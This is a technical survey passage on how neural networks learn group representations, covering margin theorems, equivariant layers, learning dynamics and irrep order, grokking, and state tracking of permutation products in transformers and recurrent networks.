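*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the theorem to sums of k numbers, where the required width is 2^{2k−1}(p − 1)/2. Adding four numbers modulo 47 takes 2,944 neurons by this formula. In a trained network of that width, each neuron had almost exactly one frequency, and together the neurons covered every frequency.

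### Non-commutative groups

Morwani and colleagues prove that, for a group whose irreps are all real, each neuron in a network with the largest margin uses one non-trivial irrep, and every non-trivial irrep appears. A width of twice the sum of the cubes of the irreps' dimensions is sufficient.

Here the proof cannot weight all wrong answers equally, because the sign irrep would then always win, although it cannot solve the task. Morwani and colleagues instead choose weights that make all the irreps tie. These weights are positive only if

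$$\sum_{\rho\neq\text{trivial}} d_\rho^{3/2}\,\chi_\rho(g)<0\quad\text{for every }g\neq e,$$

where d_ρ is the dimension of ρ and χ_ρ its character. In the triangle group the sum is 1 − 2.83 = −1.83 for rotations and −1 for reflections, so the condition holds. It also holds for S₄ and S₅, though in S₅ it only just does for cycles of all five objects, where the sum is −0.30. For groups that fail it, Morwani and colleagues describe further conditions under which each neuron still uses one irrep but only some irreps appear.

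Their experiments used networks wider than the theorem requires:

| Task | Sufficient width | Neurons in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 71 | 280 | 500 |
| S₃ | 18 | 30 |
| S₄ | 126 | 200 |
| S₅ | 1,190 | 2,000 |

On S₅, the margin again approached the predicted value. By the end of training, each neuron's weights lay within a single irrep, and irreps of higher dimension had more neurons.

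A neuron reaches the bound in the proof only if its input weights are xᵀρ(a)y and yᵀρ(b)z and its output weights are xᵀρ(c)z, for three fixed vectors x, y and z. The neurons that Wu and colleagues found in trained ReLU networks have exactly this form, with x and −z taken from a ρ-set. But any three vectors of the right lengths are optimal for a single squaring neuron, so the margin argument does not explain why x and −z come from a finite set.

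### The optimum and trained networks

Many trained networks do not contain every irrep. Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five of 56 frequencies, although it had 512 neurons, more than the 448 that the theorem requires at modulus 113. Chughtai and colleagues never saw the six-dimensional irrep in 50 runs on S₅. Their networks had 128 neurons, far fewer than the 432 that Morwani and colleagues' construction uses for that irrep alone.

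The theorem does not strictly apply to either case. It covers squaring neurons that receive a and b directly, and it requires the complete table of input pairs. A trainable embedding breaks the proof at the step that optimises each neuron separately, because the neurons then share weights. This is consistent with McCracken and colleagues' finding that adding an embedding reduces the number of frequencies to a handful, but does not explain the reduction.

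The incentive to learn more frequencies may also be weak, since a few already give a comfortable margin. Eight neurons of a single frequency can get every sum right, but with a tiny margin. McCracken and colleagues found single-frequency networks, but only rarely and with unusual training settings.

The theorem of Wei and colleagues is only about the best possible weights. For networks of this kind, gradient descent is known only to reach a point where no small change improves the margin to first order, which need not be the global maximum.

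### From an equivariant network to equivariant layers

Engineers usually build an equivariant network out of equivariant layers. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves a converse. If the network as a whole is equivariant and its weights are identifiable, the group acts on every hidden layer in a way that makes each layer equivariant.

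A network's weights are identifiable if exactly one built-in symmetry of the hidden layers, such as a renumbering of the neurons, relates them to any other weights that give the same function. The proof takes a group element g, applies it to the input and undoes it at the output. This leaves the function of an equivariant network unchanged, so absorbing both steps into the weights of the first and last layers gives a second set of weights for the same function. By identifiability, a unique symmetry of each hidden layer relates the two sets. Uniqueness ensures that the symmetry for gh is the one for g combined with the one for h, so these symmetries form a group action. Marchetti and colleagues used the same idea for a single layer.

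The activation function determines how the group can act on neurons. For typical sigmoid-like functions the group can only permute them, and for tanh it can also flip their signs. Permuting neurons usually gives a reducible representation. For example, if the group contains only the identity and a left-right mirroring, a neuron may have a separate partner with the mirrored filter. The sum and the difference of the two filters each belong to one irrep, but neither filter does on its own. The theorem therefore implies that every layer has the symmetry, but not that individual neurons are irreducible.

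### Why existence is weaker than discovery

Shahverdi and colleagues illustrate the role of identifiability with a network that has two inputs and two hidden neurons. The first neuron computes σ(x₁ + x₂) and the second σ(2x₁ + 3x₂), but the output is −2 times the first and does not depend on the second. Swapping the inputs therefore leaves the output unchanged, but the hidden layer is not equivariant because no neuron computes σ(3x₁ + 2x₂). Setting the second neuron's weights to zero gives the same function with equivariant layers.

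So the function has an equivariant set of weights, but training could still have stopped at the other set. Weight decay would remove this neuron, since its weights add to the penalty and contribute nothing to the function, but the theorem does not cover training. It also assumes that the network is exactly equivariant, and it does not determine which group action appears in the hidden layers. Shahverdi and colleagues call the result existential and say that it does not explain how such weights emerge during optimisation.

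For many activation functions, the existence of suitable weights is only a conjecture. Proofs cover tanh, a broad family of sigmoid-like functions, high powers and some linear networks. ReLU is harder because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, so a pair of neurons can pass a signal through the layer linearly. Four neurons that compute ReLU(±x₁) and ReLU(±x₂) let the next layer reconstruct any point of the plane, so the whole network can be equivariant under every rotation. Yet no linear map of the four activations reproduces the effect of rotating the input by 45 degrees, because after the rotation the neurons would switch on across diagonal lines instead of the axes.

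*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) shows that the problem is not confined to rare cases. In any ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have at least two units, the weights are identifiable in some open region of weight space. But there are also open regions where a continuous family of different weights gives the same function, even though no neuron is superfluous. The theory does not yet cover standard language models, because it excludes skip connections and identifiability is an open problem for deep networks with softmax attention.

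Shahverdi and colleagues looked for the predicted structure in small four-layer networks trained on CIFAR10, a collection of tiny photographs. Some networks reconstructed the image and others classified it. The first activation function was tanh or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that satisfies the same identity. They then fitted the linear map that best imitates left-right mirroring inside the network and measured its relative error:

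| Task | First activation | Error after the activation | Error after the next linear step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | tanh | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| Reconstruction | GELU | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Classification | tanh | 0.077 | 0.054 |
| Classification | GELU | 0.19 | 0.064 |

In the tanh networks, most filters were symmetric or had a mirrored partner, sometimes with the sign reversed, as the theorem predicts. The GELU reconstruction network had many pairs of opposite filters, which bypass the nonlinearity. Its error falls after the next linear step because the two filters in each pair can recombine there. All the networks were trained on mirrored images, and the second half of training added a penalty for responding differently to an image and its mirror image. The experiment therefore tests whether a nearly equivariant network has nearly equivariant layers, but not whether a network would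 become equivariant without the mirrored images and the penalty.

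## Why does gradient descent find these features, and in what order?

The margin theorems describe the best possible weights but not how training reaches them. Two theories from 2026 describe how the weights change during training, for any finite group. Both build on earlier analyses of modular addition, in which frequencies compete within each neuron.

The two theories share a starting point. As in the margin proof, only the product term of a squaring neuron matters. While the network's outputs are still small, a neuron with input weights u(a) and v(b), and output weights w(c) that average zero, can reduce the error only by increasing

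$$\sum_{a,b} u(a)\,v(b)\,w(ab).$$

The group Fourier transform splits this sum into one term for each irrep. In the first theory, neurons compete during training, and the neurons that learn first change the task for the others. The second theory analyzes each neuron separately.

### One irrep at a time

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti and colleagues train a two-layer network to output the product of k group elements. They represent each element by using it to permute the entries of a fixed list of |G| numbers, called the encoding. One-hot vectors are the special case where the list has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The activation function is a polynomial of degree k, the loss is the squared error over all |G|ᵏ sequences, and the weights start very close to zero.

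From such a start, a neuron is either dormant, with weights too small to affect the output, or active. Training then repeats a cycle:

1. Each dormant neuron slowly turns its weights towards higher utility, which is the average match between its output and the part of the target that the active neurons do not yet produce.
2. The neurons with the highest utility suddenly grow and become active.
3. The active neurons quickly reduce the error as far as they can, and the loss drops.
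4. The part of the target they have learned no longer contributes to the utility, so the remaining dormant neurons turn towards something else.

A neuron of fixed size has the highest utility when all its weight is in one irrep and its complex conjugate. The neurons that activate together therefore learn one irrep, and after step 3 the network outputs exactly the target's components in the irreps learned so far. These components are orthogonal, so learning a new irrep does not disturb the old ones. The loss curve looks like a staircase, with a long plateau before each drop.

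The theorems cover which irrep has the highest utility and how low the loss can go once neurons have aligned with it. Marchetti and colleagues assume that enough neurons activate at once and that these neurons stay aligned with the same irrep while the loss falls. They observed this continued alignment in their experiments.

### The score that sets the order

The next irrep to be learned is the one with the highest score among those still missing:

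$$\text{score}(\rho)=\frac{\lVert\hat x(\rho)\rVert^{\,k+1}}{(C_\rho\, n_\rho)^{(k-1)/2}}.$$

Here x̂(ρ) is the encoding's Fourier coefficient, and its norm is the largest factor by which this matrix stretches a vector. The dimension of the irrep is n_ρ, and C_ρ is 1 for a real irrep and 2 otherwise. With a single 1 as input, every non-trivial irrep has a norm of 1, so only the denominator matters:

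| Irrep | Two inputs | Three inputs | Five inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-dimensional, S₃ | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Four-dimensional, S₅ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Five-dimensional, S₅ | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Six-dimensional, S₅ | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.028 |

Networks learn small irreps first, and the delay before they learn larger ones grows with the length of the sequence. When Marchetti and colleagues trained a network on the symmetry group of an equilateral triangle with two to five inputs, it learned the sign irrep before the two-dimensional one, and the delay grew with each added input. However, they also increased the size of the starting weights, from 0.0000002 for two inputs to 0.002 for five, so the delays are not directly comparable.

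They suggest that this bias is the low-to-high order that Chughtai and colleagues expected, and that it did not show up in those experiments because it is weak with two inputs. The score fits the absence of the six-dimensional irrep from the 50 runs on S₅, but it does not explain why the standard irrep appeared more often than its product with the sign, since both are real and four-dimensional and so have the same score. The score also predicts only when a network learns an irrep, not whether it does. In the theory, a wide enough network eventually learns every irrep present in the encoding, while the networks of Chughtai and colleagues stopped after a few.

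A modest change in the encoding can reverse the order. With two inputs, the norm is cubed, so the triangle group's two-dimensional irrep is learned before the sign irrep once its norm is 12% larger than the sign irrep's. With five inputs, it must be 26% larger. Marchetti and colleagues chose encodings with well-separated strengths for their main demonstrations, and note that clean staircases are more reliable when the low-dimensional irreps are much stronger. These experiments therefore show that the order follows the encoding, but give little evidence of how strong the bias is in ordinary training. In later experiments on running products, a transformer control did not follow the predicted order.

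C_ρn_ρ in the denominator is the size of the matrices needed to write the irrep with real numbers. A clock frequency needs 2×2 matrices, so it scores 0.71 with two inputs, like the triangle's two-dimensional irrep. The matching irreps of the dihedral group also score 0.71, but the dicyclic group's quaternionic irreps need 4×4 matrices and score 0.5. Their lower score agrees with the slower learning of the dicyclic group, although those networks were transformers trained on part of the table.

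### Why depth reduces the width

A two-layer network has to combine all k elements in one step. Marchetti and colleagues prove that the following number of neurons is enough to do this exactly:

$$(k+1)\,2^k\sum_\rho n_\rho^{\,k+1}.$$

For S₃ and two inputs, this gives 3 × 4 × (1 + 1 + 8) = 120. Multiplying k matrices and comparing the result with a candidate takes n_ρᵏ⁺¹ products of matrix entries. Building one product of k numbers takes 2ᵏ polynomial neurons, one for each choice of signs. The factor k + 1 comes from copies with shifted phases, which cancel unwanted terms in complex irreps.

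The formula gives enough neurons, but fewer can suffice. All irreps of S₃ are real, so the copies are unnecessary, and squaring neurons need only half the sign choices. Without the trivial irrep, that leaves 2 × (1 + 8) = 18 neurons, the width in Morwani and colleagues' theorem.

Still, the number of neurons grows exponentially with k. For cyclic groups with a pure power as the activation, the formula gives (k + 1)2ᵏ⁻¹|G| neurons, which is 6|G| for two inputs and 16|G| for three. Marchetti and colleagues trained 800 networks on cyclic groups of up to 100 elements, and training fully succeeded at widths consistent with these values. Somewhat narrower networks often found partial solutions, but their training was unstable.

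Deeper networks can avoid this growth because group composition is associative. A recurrent network, which reads one element at a time and updates a hidden state, can multiply the elements in order, as in ((g₁g₂)g₃)g₄. Marchetti and colleagues construct its weights from a two-layer network that multiplies two elements. At each step, the recurrent weights decode the product so far and feed it back in as the left-hand factor. Their matrix is block-diagonal, with one block per irrep, so different irreps never mix. The network's width does not depend on the length of the sequence.

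A network with several layers can instead multiply neighbouring pairs in parallel, then pairs of the results. Eight elements take three layers, with four products in the first, two in the second and one in the third. For eight elements of S₃, the three designs compare as follows, with 120 neurons for each two-element product:

| Network | Neurons | Steps or layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer | 1,184,256 | one hidden layer |
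| Recurrent | 120, reused | 7 steps |
| Multilayer | 480 + 240 + 120 = 840 | 3 hidden layers |

These constructions prove that efficient weights exist. Marchetti and colleagues say that gradient descent reliably finds efficient solutions in deeper networks, but their theory of dormant and active neurons covers only two-layer networks.

### Each neuron settles on one irrep

The second theory, in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, covers two inputs, a and b, and describes how each neuron changes until training ends. The network has one hidden layer of squaring neurons, with separate input weights for a and b, and trains on the complete multiplication table. In the first stage of training, the weight vectors change direction but keep a fixed length, while a small constant scales the output. In the second stage, the directions stay fixed and only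 the scale grows.

The small scale keeps all the logits near zero, so the network gives every answer almost the same probability. In this regime the loss is approximately a sum of separate terms, one for each neuron, and each neuron climbs the sum over u(a)v(b)w(ab) independently of the others. He and colleagues prove that, with probability one over the random start, each neuron then converges to a single irrep and its conjugate. Its three Fourier coefficients, which are matrices, all have rank one and line up across the layers. For a real irrep this means that, up to positive factors,

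$$u(a)=x^{\top}\rho(a)\,y,\qquad v(b)=y^{\top}\rho(b)\,z,\qquad w(c)=x^{\top}\rho(c)\,z$$

for three vectors x, y and z. These are the weights that reach the bound in the margin proof.

The proof classifies all the points where the neuron could stop changing. At some of them, the weight is divided between two irreps, or the coefficients have rank higher than one. These points are unstable, so the slightest imbalance grows and moves the neuron away. A random start has probability zero of leading to any of the other unwanted points. The only remaining points have one irrep and coefficients of rank one.

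Rank one also clarifies how such a network could multiply matrices. The product of a neuron's two inputs is

$$u(a)v(b)=x^{\top}\rho(a)\,yy^{\top}\rho(b)\,z.$$

The matrix yyᵀ between the two factors keeps only one direction, so no single neuron computes an entry of ρ(ab). But if many neurons have vectors y spread evenly in all directions, their matrices yyᵀ average to a multiple of the identity, which leaves a multiple of xᵀρ(ab)z. Including the output weights and averaging over x and z too gives the character of abc⁻¹. So many neurons together can produce the logits that Chughtai and colleagues proposed, even though Stander and colleagues found no individual neurons that multiply matrices.

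He and colleagues prove only for abelian groups that the irreps are uniformly distributed over the neurons, as are the phases within each irrep. The correct answer then gets the highest logit, with the same two smaller false peaks as in modular addition. For other groups, the theorem describes individual neurons but does not guarantee that together they give the right answer. The proof that the loss falls to zero in the second stage has to assume that they do.

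Even the abelian results exclude groups in which a non-trivial irrep equals its own conjugate, such as the twelve-hour clock, where this happens at frequency 6. The proofs of how fast training converges are narrower still. One assumes that the neuron already has a single irrep and shows that the phases align exponentially fast. The other assumes that the phases are already aligned and shows that the irrep with the largest initial coefficient comes to dominate.

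He et al. tested the non-commutative case on a group of order 21, which has three one-dimensional irreps and two three-dimensional ones. They trained a network of 512 neurons with the two-stage procedure, and it computed all 441 products correctly. Each neuron kept only one irrep and its conjugate. The second-largest singular value of its coefficient matrix fell from nearly the size of the largest to almost zero, so the matrix became approximately rank one.

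The proof establishes convergence to a single irrep only for the small-logit approximation of the loss. Over any fixed period of training, a small enough scale keeps the approximate weights close to the true ones, but the bound on their difference grows exponentially with time. Since the convergence result holds in the limit of infinite time, this bound is not enough to extend it to the true loss.

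The rank-one result also needs an exception for quaternionic irreps. The smallest example is the quaternion group, which has eight elements, ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k. For real weights, the Fourier coefficient in its two-dimensional irrep is a 2×2 matrix whose determinant is proportional to the sum of the squares of four real numbers. This sum is zero only when the whole matrix is zero, so the rank is either zero or two. This agrees with the higher rank that Wu and colleagues found for quaternionic irreps.

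### Small irreps first, large irreps more often

The two theories seem to disagree about which irreps training favours. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, the highest value a neuron can reach in an irrep falls with the irrep's dimension, at the same rate as Marchetti and colleagues' score for two inputs. This would favour small irreps, but in the paper's experiment on S₄, more neurons settled on the larger ones.

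Random initialization may explain why more neurons learn irreps of higher dimension. The functions belonging to a d-dimensional irrep span d² of the |G| dimensions, so on average they account for a fraction d²/|G| of a random weight vector's squared length. For the triangle group, that fraction is two thirds for the two-dimensional irrep and one sixth for the sign irrep. The sign irrep has the higher maximum, but more starting points lead to the two-dimensional irrep. Morwani and colleagues' wide networks for S₅ likewise had more neurons for irreps of higher dimension.

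Both patterns can occur in the same network, because one concerns when neurons activate and the other concerns how many neurons learn each irrep. A few neurons for the sign irrep could activate first and cause the first drop in the loss, while most of the others are still turning towards larger irreps. The set-ups also differ. He et al. hold every neuron at the same length, so none can activate early, and in the first stage no neuron is affected by what the others have learned.

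### The delay before generalisation

Neither theory explains grokking for general groups. Both analyze networks trained on every possible input, so there are no unseen examples on which accuracy could improve late in training. Tian's *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) derives scaling laws for how features emerge in group arithmetic. Tian's earlier *Composing Global Optimizers to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (2024) takes an algebraic approach, and Marchetti and colleagues count it among works that attribute such features to a simplicity bias in gradient descent.

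Neurons may not be essential to the phenomenon. *Emergence in Non-Neural Models* (Mallinar et al., 2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic in a learner that is not a neural network. The learner builds its features from the average gradient outer product, a matrix that records which input directions most affect the predictions. A theory based on neurons competing for irreps would not cover such a learner.

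An experiment with transformers suggests that the delay depends on how the architecture suits the group. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, forced the vectors passed between layers to have length one, so that they could carry information only in their direction. The output weights had length one too, which kept the logits within fixed limits. The networks trained on 30% of the table, with ten random starts for each design:

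| Task | Standard network | Spherical network |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | about 54,000 passes | about 2,400 passes |
| Multiplication modulo 113 | about 28,000 passes | about 2,300 passes |
| S₅ | about 40,000 passes, 8 of 10 runs | no success in 10 runs |

The figures for multiplication are the average time to reach 95% accuracy on unseen pairs. On addition, the spherical networks improved on training and unseen pairs at the same time, without a separate period of memorisation. Keeping only their five strongest frequencies preserved over 99% of the accuracy, so they had still learned waves. On S₅, they fitted the training pairs perfectly but stayed near chance on unseen pairs for 100,000 passes.

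Yildirim concludes that the constraint suits the circles of modular addition but not the higher-dimensional structure of S₅. The result rules out the idea that the constraint makes all training easier. The geometric explanation is less certain, because the features for S₅ also lie on a sphere. The squared entries of a d×d orthogonal matrix always add up to d, so every permutation's matrix has the same length. The obstacle may be how the network combines the matrices, or the training settings. The S₅ runs used a higher learning rate than the addition runs because no model had converged at the earlier rates. Yildirim does not claim that a spherical network cannot represent the solution.

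A second change to the architecture, fixing the attention to weight all positions equally, gave a similar contrast. It removed the delay on addition in all ten standard networks. On S₅, standard networks with this change still reached about 99% accuracy, but no faster than before.

### Why the irreps vary with the random start

In September 2026, Levine listed how the learned irreps depend on the random initial weights as an open problem for mathematicians. The problem concerns a fixed finite group and a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow with weight decay from random Gaussian weights. The irreps visible in the trained network's outputs are a random subset of the group's irreps. The goal is to find the probability of each subset as a function of the network's width and the strength of the weight decay.

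For addition modulo a prime, a network is equally likely to learn any nonzero frequency, because relabelling the numbers can turn any such frequency into any other without changing the distribution of the initial weights. How many frequencies survive training, and in what combinations, remains open.

Nanda and colleagues' transformer, trained with a modulus of 113, used only five of the 56 possible frequencies. The theory of He and colleagues suggests that each neuron draws its frequency independently and uniformly. If so, the chance that the transformer's 512 neurons would miss any of the 56 is only about 1 in 180. However, the transformer had a trainable embedding and weight decay and was trained on only part of the table, and the theory includes none of these conditions.

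For S₅, the random start would favour the six-dimensional irrep, which accounts for 36 of the 120 dimensions, more than any other, yet Chughtai and colleagues never saw a network learn it. Many neurons may start towards this irrep but not enough to complete a circuit, so that weight decay later removes them or they move to another irrep. No theorem yet describes this second selection, in which the usefulness of one neuron's irrep depends on what the other neurons have learned.

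## What do networks store when they track a running product?

In state tracking, a network reads a long sequence of moves and must output, after each one, the product of all the moves so far. If someone keeps shuffling five cups, for instance, the running product is the cups' current arrangement. After the moves x₁, x₂, …, x_t the state is

$$q_t=x_t\cdots x_2x_1,$$

with the newest move on the left. A network could solve this task by storing the matrix ρ(q_t), or a point on an orbit, and updating it with every move. It could also avoid storing a running state and work the product out from the whole sequence each time.

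### Why five objects are harder than three

A network can track the product of permutations of three objects without following the moves in order. These permutations are the symmetries of a triangle, and each can be written as rᵃsᵇ, where r is a rotation by a third of a turn, s is a reflection, a is 0, 1 or 2, and b is 0 or 1. Since sr = r²s, a reflection reverses all the turning that came before it. The final state therefore depends only on the number of reflections modulo 2 and the total turning modulo 3, where a turn counts as negative if an odd number of reflections follow it. A network that processes all positions at once can compute whether the number of reflections after each turn is odd or even, and then add up the signed turns, however long the sequence is.

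This shortcut exists because S₃ is solvable, meaning that repeated quotients break it down into abelian groups. Its rotations form an abelian subgroup, and the quotient by them has two elements, so it is abelian too. A₅, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects, is not solvable because it is not abelian and has no normal subgroups except the identity and itself. S₅ contains A₅, so it is not solvable either.

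Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) explain in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that circuits of a fixed depth can track S₃, but tracking S₅ is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹ (Barrington, 1986), whose circuits get deeper with the logarithm of the input's length. This matters for transformers because they have a fixed number of layers. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) review two results that apply this to networks in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. Liu and colleagues (2022) found that transformers can learn shortcuts for solvable systems, although the shortcuts do badly on sequences of unfamiliar lengths. Merrill and colleagues (2024) proved that a common type of recurrent network has the same trouble with non-solvable systems as transformers do.

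These limits rest on the widely held but unproved belief that fixed-depth circuits cannot solve every problem in NC¹. They also concern sequences of unlimited length, whereas multiplying 100 moves in pairs takes only seven rounds.

### Transition matrices as representations

A linear recurrent layer reads one input at a time and updates a state H by the rule

$$H_t=A(x_t)\,H_{t-1}+B(x_t).$$

The current input selects both the transition matrix A and the added term B. If B is zero, the state after t moves is A(x_t)⋯A(x₁)H₀. If the transition matrices also form a representation, so that A(x) = ρ(x), the state equals ρ(q_t)H₀, where q_t is the running product. Every state then lies on the orbit of the starting state H₀, and the product can be determined from the state whenever different group elements move H₀ to different points.

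The simplest case is parity, or whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. The group has two elements, and its sign irrep maps a 1 in the sequence to −1. But in popular architectures such as Mamba and DeltaNet, the eigenvalues of the transition matrix A lie between 0 and 1, which excludes −1. Grazzi and colleagues prove that, with finite precision, a linear recurrent network can compute parity at every length only if some transition matrix has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. Without one, a layer's state on a long run of 1s either converges or grows until rounding hides any further change, whereas a multiplier of −1 makes the state alternate forever. To count modulo 3, some product of transition matrices must have an eigenvalue that is not real, as a rotation by 120 degrees does.

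To test this, Grazzi and colleagues extended the eigenvalue range to between −1 and 1. They trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols, tested on up to 256, and scaled the scores so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

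Mamba's transition matrices are diagonal with real entries, so they cannot represent a rotation. DeltaNet uses matrices of the form I − βkkᵀ, where k is a unit vector. This matrix is the identity when β is 0, a projection when β is 1 and a reflection when β is 2. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) multiplies several such matrices for each input. Two reflections make a rotation, so a single layer can produce rotations.

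The number of reflections a group needs depends on the representation. If the layer uses permutation matrices, swapping two objects takes one reflection, and a permutation that moves all five objects may take four. But A₅ also has a three-dimensional irrep made of rotations, in which every element needs at most two reflections. In experiments by Siems and colleagues, a single layer learned S₃ with two reflections per input. With one reflection per input, the network needed three layers to learn it, although Siems and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for two layers.

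These tests all measure accuracy. They show that the available matrices limit which groups a layer can learn to track, but not that the trained matrices multiply like a representation.

### Language models trained on permutations

Li and colleagues trained language models on sequences of 100 permutations from S₃ or S₅, mostly starting from Pythia-160M, a small pretrained transformer. They considered four algorithms the models might learn. A model could follow the permutations one at a time through its layers, or compute the product in a fixed number of layers. It could also multiply longer and longer segments in a tree, which they call the associative algorithm, or find the parity of the product quickly and use a tree for the rest.

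To tell these algorithms apart, Li and colleagues changed the first move of a sequence, which changes the final state. They then restored the original activations at the first few positions in one layer and checked whether the original answer came back. In a tree, each position summarises a segment that doubles in length with every layer, so the number of positions to restore should grow exponentially with depth. Both groups of models they found had this pattern. In the second group, restoring a prefix after the early layers gave answers of the wrong parity, because the parity had already reached the last position. They found no evidence of either of the first two algorithms.

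Results from linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, matched this division. The probes could recover parity from early layers in the parity-assisted models, but only from the last layer, or not at all, in the others. The parity-assisted models also had attention heads that attended mainly to odd permutations. One head in a model trained on S₃ did so at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the highest-scoring head in an associative model.

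Models trained on the same group can learn different algorithms, even when their runs differ only in the order of the training data. Pythia models pretrained on text usually learned the associative algorithm, while those trained from scratch usually learned the parity-assisted one. Training on parity first made both Pythia and GPT-2 models learn the parity-assisted algorithm.

In parity-assisted models of S₃, the activations for the six states form a triangular prism. One direction separates even from odd permutations, and the other two place the states in three pairs, each with one even and one odd member. Combining the sign irrep with a triangular orbit of the two-dimensional irrep gives this shape. But the pairing is weak evidence for irreps, because there are only six ways to pair the even and odd permutations of S₃, and each consists of the left or right cosets of a two-element subgroup.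 The models did not all use the same pairing.

For S₅, a similar plot showed four clusters that depended on the position of one object, with two of its five positions sharing a cluster. The standard irrep would place the five positions at equal distances from one another in four dimensions. The plot could not show this because it had only two directions besides parity.

### Transformers that find the class but not the state

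Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers from scratch and studied how they fail. A four-layer transformer was trained on A₄, the group of 12 even permutations of four objects. The identity and the three double swaps form a normal subgroup, V₄, and the quotient A₄/V₄ is the cyclic group C₃. Between positions 17 and 100, the transformer identified the correct coset of V₄ 99.96% of the time but the exact state only 24.98% of the time. Each coset has four members, so a network that finds the coset and picks a member at random would identify the exact state 25% of the time. The output probabilities support this reading, since within the correct coset they differed from uniform by only 0.0002 bits on average. On the cyclic group C₈, the same design identified the exact state 99.26% of the time.

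The size of the coset predicts the accuracy for other groups as well:

| Group | Elements | Coset size | Predicted exact accuracy | Measured, when the coset is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₃ | 6 | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3–33.4% |
| A₄ | 12 | 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| SL(2,3) | 24 | 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| S₄ | 24 | 12 | 8.3% | 8.3–8.4% |
| S₅ | 120 | 60 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

A₄ and SL(2,3), a group of 2×2 matrices with entries modulo 3, both have C₃ as the quotient. But their cosets differ in size, and accuracy varies with coset size.

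The normal subgroup in each row is the commutator subgroup, generated by the elements of the form aba⁻¹b⁻¹. The quotient by this subgroup is the group's largest abelian quotient, and it contains exactly the information in the one-dimensional irreps. Numbers commute, so these irreps map ab and ba to the same number. A₄, for example, has three one-dimensional complex irreps and one three-dimensional irrep, and the transformer's answers reflected only the one-dimensional ones. A₅'s only one-dimensional irrep is the trivial one, and the transformers stayed at chance on that group.

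Zhang and Li prove that these cosets are all that one can recover without using the order of the moves. Suppose an output depends only on which moves occurred and how often. Swapping two neighbouring moves leaves the output unchanged but can change the product by any commutator, so from three moves onward the output must be constant on the cosets. Some sets of moves still make certain products more likely than others. With f members per coset and random moves from the whole group, the best possible accuracy exceeds 1/f after t moves by at most

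$$\left(1-\frac1f\right)\sqrt{\frac{t+3}{2^{t+1}}}.$$

For S₃ at position 17, this allows an excess of about 0.6 percentage points. The proof uses the group Fourier transform to show that only irreps of dimension two or more contribute to the excess, and that their contributions shrink as the sequence gets longer. In 28 of the trained transformers, shuffling the earlier moves indeed changed the output very little beyond the first few positions.

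More training did not remove the limitation. After five million updates on S₄, one transformer tracked the exact state for only nine positions, and after position 16 its accuracy within the correct coset was still 8.3%. Adding layers helped more. For networks with the same type of architecture as Li and colleagues' Pythia models, the median length tracked exactly on S₃ rose from 6.5 moves with three layers to 39 with twelve, although the deeper networks also had more parameters. A transformer trained on S₄ with another recipe tracked the non-abelian quotient S₄/V₄, which is isomorphic to S₃, almost perfectly for 20 positions, but its accuracy fell to 72% by position 100.

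A control experiment tests whether the ordering score of Marchetti and colleagues could explain these results. The group S₃ × C₃ combines a triangle with an independent three-hour clock, and Zhang and Li chose the input encoding so that the clock's irrep and the triangle's two-dimensional irrep had the same score. All three transformers learned the clock with at least 98.6% accuracy but learned only the parity of the triangle's state. Among the three states with that parity, they chose the right one 33.4% of the time, which is about chance. So equal scores did not produce equal learning, presumably because tracking the triangle's irrep requires the order of the moves and tracking the clock's doesn't. The original theorem doesn't cover this experiment, since it concerns two-layer networks with a different loss and assumes that no scores are tied.

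### Recurrent networks and non-normal subgroups

A recurrent network, which updates its state one move at a time, can store more kinds of partial information about the running product than a network that combines segments in a tree. The move x turns the coset qH into xqH for any subgroup H, so a recurrent network can track the cosets of any subgroup. A tree that stores only a coset for each half of a sequence can find the coset of the whole product only when H is normal, so it must use quotient groups.

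Zhang and Li trained LSTMs and GRUs, two standard types of recurrent network, with about as many parameters as the transformers. On S₅, one LSTM passed through a chain of subgroups, each of which leaves more objects in place than the one before:

| What the coset determines | States left over | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of one object | 24 | 4.2% | 4.1–4.2% |
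| Locations of two objects | 6 | 16.7% | 16.4–17.0% |
| Locations of three objects | 2 | 50.0% | 48.1–51.3% |

It then learned the exact state. None of these subgroups is normal, and the network never went through a stage of tracking parity. The other two LSTMs tracked parity first and then the cosets of non-normal subgroups, but had not learned the exact state when training ended.

All six recurrent networks trained on A₅ went through a stage in which they tracked the cosets of a three-element subgroup H, with accuracy near one third. On average, 97% of their wrong answers lay in the correct coset qH. Only 9.8% lay in Hq, close to the 10% expected if the networks were tracking qH. This result describes a stage in learning to track products, so it does not settle the dispute over cosets in networks that multiply only two elements.

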